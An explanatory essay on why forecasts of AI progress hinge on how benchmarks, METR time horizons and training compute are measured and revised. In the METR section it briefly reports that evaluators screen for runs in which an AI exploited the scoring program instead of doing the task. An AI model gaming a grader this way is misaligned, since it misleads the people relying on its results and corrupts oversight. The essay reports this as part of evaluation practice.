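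Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and this one is hard to check against later results because ARC Prize's results table lists scores from both harnesses in one column without labeling them. The shift is small only because scores were rising so fast. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about one point a month. At that pace, the same 32 points would have taken more than two and a half years to gain.

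### FrontierMath

Unlike SWE-bench Verified's problems, FrontierMath's are unpublished, apart from a dozen samples. This makes contamination less of a worry, but it means few outsiders could find the mistakes. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three lower difficulty tiers and 88% on the top one, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

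A forecaster in 2025 might have been asked whether any AI would score 60% on the lower tiers by the end of 2026. Epoch AI now puts the original version's error rate on those tiers at 43%, so if a model can't get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57%. The answer would then be no on the original version, however good AI became, but it was yes by June on the corrected one. Digital Applied found that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their order mostly unchanged, so a question about which company would lead was much safer than one about a threshold.

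Faulty questions also limit meaningful scores on older tests. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a score much above 93% is suspicious. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, close enough for the differences to be noise, and that companies have stopped reporting the test. MMLU's lead author then helped write Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

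### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One remedy is to combine many tests so that the series can go on when any single test saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It borrows a method from school examinations, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

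score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

C is the model's capability, its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. ARC-AGI-1 and a machine-learning test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI-1 but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

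Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from scores alone. If models that do well everywhere else fail a new test, the fit assigns the test a high difficulty. This works only because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Earlier choices about the scores also affect the index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index uses each model's best score across settings and rescales tests with known error rates, including the original FrontierMath.

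The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI pins the scale at two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If c stands for a model's capability before this rescaling,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet).

Epoch AI refits the scores whenever a test is added, and warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, so the other scores are rescaled to fit them. If new tests increase the estimated distance between those two models by 5% before rescaling, while a later model's distance from Sonnet stays the same, a score of 170 for the later model would drop to about 168. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so that drop is equal to about a month and a half of progress.

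Actual revisions have been about this size. Around the start of 2026, the index scored Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, at 154. A later fit scored it at 153.06, and under that fit the first model above 154 was GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December. The date for "an AI reaches 154" therefore became 23 days later after both models were out.

A forecaster can fix a threshold on the index in advance, but the meaning of "ECI of 170" could change, because Epoch AI says it may revisit the two pinned values. A better wording is "as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which is equivalent to 170 today and would keep its meaning if the units changed. As with METR's time horizons, the forecaster also has to specify which published figure counts and which end of the uncertainty interval must pass the threshold. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3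 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, the bottom of that interval would reach a given threshold almost three months after the central estimate.

A single number may not be enough to describe a model. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four separate skills instead, on the grounds that a single scale of difficulty can't represent tests that are trivial for people and hard for AI. The single scale seems adequate for comparing AI models with one another, but it is much less convincing as a measure of how close they are to people.

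### The AI 2025 forecasting survey

Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, along with several risks and effects of AI. There were 421 forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, and half expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
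|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which most of the scores at least doubled. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters' 88% was about seven points too high. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling and doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because the estimates it knew of put only 5% to 10% of the problems as faulty. OpenAI's audit makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation than it seemed then. But Fable 5's 95% means that some model had passed 88% by June 2026, so the forecasters were less than six months early.

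The outcomes are less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and raised it after publication, which increased the forecasters' error from about six points to nearly thirteen. The RE-Bench result covers one model on five of the seven tasks, and better models may have gone untested. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest the tasks allow.

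The forecasters' best result was on FrontierMath, using the version that Epoch AI later corrected. They predicted the published score of 40.7% almost exactly, without knowing that two fifths of the test was broken. If the highest possible score was 57%, then 40.7% is about 71% of the problems that a model could get right. A forecaster who had correctly estimated how much of the mathematics AI would be able to do would have answered 71% and scored badly.

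The survey's forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One question, about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

### What a settled score says about transformation

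Benchmarks have worked better as forecasting questions than anything on general AI. All five in the survey resolved within about a year, and forecasters could learn from the results. Outsiders can also check a good deal, since ARC Prize publishes replays of the games behind its scores. High scores have sometimes coincided with important achievements. In the months when AI was solving FrontierMath problems, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also solved open research problems.

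A model can pass a test without much affecting the work that the test imitates. RE-Bench sets a score of 1 at the level of human experts, and AI passed that score by the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't conclude from this that AI could automate AI research, because RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects run in parallel across millions of lines of code. Lee makes the same point about jobs in general. Tests need self-contained tasks that are easy to mark, but people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

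Before any model came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that such a score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra got 99.9%. Other tests of the same model support that caution. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which covers many kinds of work, the same as the model it replaced. Whether a forecaster saw a revolution or no progress that summer would have depended on which of the two they had picked as a proxy for general progress. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index the next day.

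Low scores can be just as misleading. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a score of 7.8% on puzzle games that untrained people can finish, but it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

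## Task-horizon length

A score of 7.8% on a set of puzzle games is hard to relate to anything outside the games. METR's time horizons are much easier to picture because they express test results in hours of human work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph of these horizons often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR reports task horizons in hours, which are a fixed unit, but the number of hours depends on the tasks it chooses, the people it times and the curve it uses to convert passes and failures into hours. Since March 2025 it has changed the tasks twice and corrected the curve once.

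### How METR gets from test runs to hours

METR used a suite of 228 tasks for most of 2026. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, 5 come from RE-Bench, and 66 are very short software tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR ignores failed attempts, and when several people finish a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times so that one slow person skews the result less than in an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no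 usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

The AI then attempts each task six times. METR picks the scaffold beforehand by testing options on a small, separate set of tasks. After the attempts, METR looks for runs in which the AI exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. Testing one model usually takes at least a week or two.

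Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that an AI's chance of success p on a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t))).

METR chooses h and β separately for each AI so that the curve best fits that AI's passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to families of similar tasks, so twenty variants of one task count as about four and a half tasks.

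Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose an AI passes 80% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The curve reaches even odds halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so h is 2 hours, which is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of 8 hours. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as task length rises by a factor of 16, so β is 1. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is a quarter of 2 hours, or 30 minutes, which matches the original assumption.

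Real curves tend to be flatter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 should complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The same curve would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, while Ord's model, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, would give about two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every AI would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

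### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR's website and Kwa's note reject several common readings of the figure:

- It isn't how long an AI can work on its own. The two hours are human hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.
- It doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.
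- It isn't two hours of an experienced employee's work. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so they are more like new hires or freelancers.
- It doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
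- It doesn't mean that people can delegate anything shorter than two hours. Some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- It isn't a total. An AI that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times.

Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

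Task-horizon length may not apply at all to some work. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Pay should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes, and Kwa doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because projects that take people months usually involve colleagues and a manager, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or that it can do one with no feedback at all. Kwa says neither interpretation is the right one, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. A forecast that AI will reach a three-year horizon by 2029 therefore doesn't yet have a definite meaning.

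### Three sets of tasks in twenty months

| Date | What METR changed or announced | What happened to the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Version 1.0, about 170 tasks | Doubling time of about 7 months |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, 228 tasks | Faster recent trend, about 4 months |
| 3 March 2026 | Correction to the curve | Recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20% |
| 8 May 2026 | Warning about values above 16 hours | No new values in that range are reliable |
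| 20 November 2026 | TH2, with much longer tasks | Doubling time of about 3.6 months |

METR needed version 1.1 because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The new tasks do not fully explain the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the original paper had already mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. If horizons double every 3.6 months rather than every seven, they grow tenfold a year instead of about 3.3-fold.

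The March correction lowered the 50% horizons of strong AIs, but tended to raise those of weak ones and generally raised 80% horizons. A forecaster using 80% horizons would therefore have seen measured horizons move closer to the target, while one using 50% horizons for the latest models would have seen them move further from it.

Even after the correction, the estimates for the best models were very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, two forecasters could date the same level of ability more than a year apart without either contradicting the data.

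Alexander Barry, in the research note that explained METR's correction, recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several other ways:

| Calculation | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
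| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The drop to 9 hours is the strangest result, because it shows that a more reliable model can get a lower 50% horizon. When Barry gave the AI credit for easy tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, as expected. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it has to become flatter to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

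Noise in the human times also tends to inflate long horizons, because METR has often overestimated, by chance, the length of tasks with very long recorded times. Barry found that 80% of single human attempts came within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The adjustment for this noise is very uncertain, and Barry warns against taking the adjusted figures too literally.

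The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. All these alternatives lie inside the published interval except the lowest, which is right at its edge.

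In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A question such as "Will METR report a 50% horizon above 24 hours this year?" then depended on measurements that METR considered unreliable. METR also doesn't measure every model. By August it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it cautions readers not to treat its reports as a complete record of the most capable models. A question that resolved that summer might have had to rely on a figure from May.

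### TH2 and the tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's measurements to a new suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months.

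The human times in TH2 are mostly estimates, which makes the hours on the graph less like measurements. This is understandable, since paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. If METR's estimates for long tasks were all four times too high, the true horizon would be two doublings shorter and would reach a given level about seven months later. Seven months is a pessimistic figure, because Barry's factor of four describes individual estimates on the older suite, and errors in both directions would partly cancel.

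The new trend brings one of METR's own forecasts forward by years. The original paper extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030, and Kwa considers that date among the paper's most important results. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, which is 2.1 doublings short of 167. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the one-month horizon in about April 2027. Much of the difference presumably reflects faster progress, but the tasks have changed too. A forecaster who made a bet about the 2030 date would want to know whether TH2 results can be used to settle it.

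METR also included tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is a sign of progress, but it is consistent with the lack of useful designs, because clearing the bar is evidently a different standard from producing something METR would use. A forecast that AI will "design a good evaluation" would have to specify which standard applies.

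METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict with much confidence how quickly models will improve on them. These tasks still matter, because the AI systems that forecasters worry about would have to choose research directions as well as write code. Companies can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but this is much harder for work whose value takes months to become clear. An AI could therefore reach a one-month horizon on checkable tasks and still need people to decide which tasks are worth spending a month on.

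### How far the errors move a date

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They then tested their models on held-out families of tasks. The models predicted results better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures, though the margins were often small compared with the uncertainty.

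Most of the improvement came from AIs of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new horizons for some of them fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch matters much more for interpreting the early part of the graph than for forecasting from today's AIs. But longer tasks could bring another flat or steep stretch, which a straight line would hide.

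Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's graph may therefore track ability well even though the times on its axis are somewhat unreliable. This should reassure someone forecasting how fast AI will improve, but not someone forecasting when it will be able to do a month of work, because that forecast depends on the times being accurate.

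*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times humans take to complete the tasks instead. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when it comes from one person or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals for AI horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28% to 47%, in the opposite direction to Barry's noise adjustment. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

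The date-shift formula, D × log2(k), converts these factors into months. A factor of 2.3, for example, is 1.2 doublings.

| Disagreement | Factor | Shift if horizons double every 3.6 months | Shift if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to count failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.3 to 2 months | 2.5 to 3.9 months |
| Whether to include public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 1.7 | 2.7 months | 5.2 months |
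| Consistently fast or slow people | 2.3 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Either end of Opus 4.6's interval | 12 | 13 months | 25 months |

The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target, so it could eventually matter more than any of these. But a 10% error reaches 1.2 doublings only when the target is 12 doublings away. From a 40-hour horizon, 12 doublings would bring the horizon to about 80 years of human work, well beyond the thresholds forecasters usually discuss.

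This comparison assumes that ErnestScribbler has found all the important errors in the trend. But the available data couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they really are, and AI would be progressing faster than the graph suggests. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the related worry that most of the longer tasks in the earlier suites had no timed human attempt. If METR consistently misjudged the length of these tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

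### Horizons on real research work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so several organisations have started to measure how AI does on work that somebody actually needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in. Applying METR's formula to those figures gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's own work:

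| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation assigns the two groups task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fits METR's curve through both points.

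The 50% horizon for October is almost the same as the one METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, 14 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, which is 18 times as long. A factor of 18 is only 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at TH2's doubling time. If the field horizon kept pace with the benchmark, a forecaster who confused the two would be wrong by a little over a year.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI task horizons in the field aren't keeping pace with those on benchmarks. It compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates of what the same models would score on METR's tasks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the field horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply, were more than 100 times as long as those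 in the field. OpenAI's field horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied.

The table supports part of this. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than TH2's trend. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about a year and a half. At that rate, closing a 33-fold gap would take almost eight years, rather than the 18 months implied by METR's doubling time. Whether a target uses 50% or 80% success may now matter far more than any of the errors in the previous table.

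But the slow growth at 80% is fragile, because both groups of tasks had success rates below 50% and the curve has to be extrapolated a long way to reach 80%. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been 22 minutes, and it would seem to have shrunk by October. Naam had more detailed data, but any estimate of this kind is sensitive to the shape of the curve on short tasks, as Barry's experiment with Opus 4.6 showed.

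The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark figure that Naam uses. METR hadn't published horizons for most of these models, so Naam inferred them from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the most advanced AI on 1 September, this gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's field horizon. That estimate looks too high given METR's later results. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is a 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is a fifth to a quarter of that, as for earlier models, then its 80% horizon would be 8 to 10 hours, or 40 to 50 times OpenAI's field horizon.

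Faisal adds that, by Naam's reckoning, the gap has roughly tripled since June. But horizons that double every 3.6 months grow only about 2.2-fold in the four months to October, so the gap with METR's trend would not have tripled even if OpenAI's field horizon hadn't grown. The comparison must therefore involve a steeper line than METR's, such as the one in *AI 2027*. Naam's evidence is stronger against that scenario than against METR's trend.

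### Are the two sets of tasks comparable?

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. The mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. The change in mix could also hide some improvement, if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents got better.

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a team delegated equal numbers of both, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. If it switched to 70% checks and 30% coding, the success rate would rise to 63% with no change in the AI.

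Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or making a bad idea work. Naam answers this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks would affect the 80% horizon most, because they cap the success rate of even a perfect AI. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in October were impossible, leaving them out would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 3.5 hours and double the 80% horizon to about 34 minutes. This correction is substantial, but it explains only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

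Another difference is that METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. METR says that newcomers' times probably overstate how long an expert would need. If a newcomer would need three times as long as these researchers, a field horizon of 2.2 hours would count as 6.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap at 50% would shrink from 18-fold to sixfold. Neither OpenAI nor METR has published a comparison that would show whether three is the right number.

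There are good reasons to think some of the gap is real, though. Kwa points out that companies can train their models on any task a program can mark, so it is hard to build automatically marked tests that don't overestimate how well AI will do elsewhere. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test marks their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

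OpenAI could find out how much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks by paying outside professionals to attempt, under METR's rules, a random sample of the work its researchers delegated in October. Their times would put the two horizons on the same scale, and the number of tasks none of them finished would give some idea of how many were impossible.

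## Training compute

Training compute is the number of operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Unlike a time horizon, it doesn't depend on which tasks an evaluator chooses or which people the evaluator times doing them. Measuring it doesn't require test questions or graded answers, and a company can estimate it before training starts. But someone has to decide which operations count as training, and the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the figure.

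### Two ways to calculate it

A language model makes its predictions using parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with P parameters and D tokens of training data, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

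This works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The other method starts from the hardware. If N chips run for L seconds, and each averages a fraction U of its peak speed of H operations per second, then

C = N × L × H × U.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to estimate its training compute with both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported 30.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to 78 days on all 16,384 chips in its cluster. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and utilisation was around 40%, so the second formula gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16% more.

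*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, compared 23 pairs of training compute estimates. The two estimation methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is unusually good agreement.

Utilisation is usually the hardest number to determine. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, used measured utilisation to estimate that training one model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 2.2 times the estimate from assuming 30% utilisation throughout. The report used 85% for one stage, although Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range. The developer may have measured how often the chips were busy rather than how close they came to peak speed.

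Even official estimates can be unreliable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate that an unnamed model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, calculated from its chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, the model would have needed roughly 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute, almost three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. Either the assumed utilisation is far too high or the chips spent much of their time on something other than ordinary training.

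### What counts as training?

The Commission wrote those guidelines because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 regulates "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California figure includes compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

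| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, even for data thrown away | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training a larger model to distil from | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training reward models and other helpers | Need not count | Not specified |
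| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not specified |

**Reinforcement learning**, which rewards a model for good answers, involves steps that the 6 × P × D formula leaves out. For GRPO, a common method, *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter and token, including two for running a frozen reference copy of the model. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) also counts about eight, but it includes two for generating the answers and none for a reference copy, which its training didn't use. A run with both steps would need ten. PPO, an older method, also trains a second model, called a critic, which raises the *Neural Thickets* count to 14. The EU exclusion for helper models would remove most or all of the critic's share.

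**Synthetic data** is training material that a model generates. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. But the company need not count any of that compute if the data is publicly accessible, so publishing a dataset could bring a model back under the threshold. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for most synthetic data because other developers can reuse the data. They would include it when the data depends on the current state of the model being trained, as in AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself. Generating each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it.

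In **distillation**, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion parameters scores every token, that takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's training compute is far below the EU threshold on its own but above it if the teacher's scoring is included. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. Its general rule is to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests that the scoring should count.

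Failed runs and other experiments use most of a company's research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

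Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months. The date-shift formula then shows how much each disagreement matters, if it affects every model on the trend equally:

| Disagreement | Factor | Date shift |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, or hardware (average) | 1.4 | 3 months |
| Measured or assumed utilisation (*Thomson*) | 2.2 | 7 months |
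| All research computing, or final runs only (OpenAI) | 10 | 20 months |
| With or without the teacher's scoring (example above) | 34 | 2.5 years |
| With or without self-play (AlphaGo Zero) | 540 | 4.5 years |

The first two rows are tolerable for most forecasts. The others are large enough that a question about training compute needs to list what counts toward it.

### Do the legal definitions hold still?

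The EU's definition changed in the three months before the Commission published it. The draft in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, while the final version allows an overall error of 30%. Two companies could therefore report figures for the same run that differ by a factor of almost 1.9 and both be within the margin. The Commission also raised the threshold at which it normally treats a model as general-purpose, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

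Another edit could cause larger errors. The draft formula counted only the parameters a model uses on each token, whereas the final one counts all parameters but applies only to dense models. Someone who overlooked the word "dense" could apply it to DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. The estimate would be 18 times too high, putting the model above 10^25 when the correct figure is about 3 × 10^24.

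Expert advice on what to count has also changed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, partly to avoid recalculating after every round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek then spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training, mostly to improve reasoning. A year after the 2024 paper, Heim co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which counts everything that directly updates the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

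Counting later training also makes it less obvious when a model crosses a threshold. A model released at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could pass California's threshold months later, through an update.

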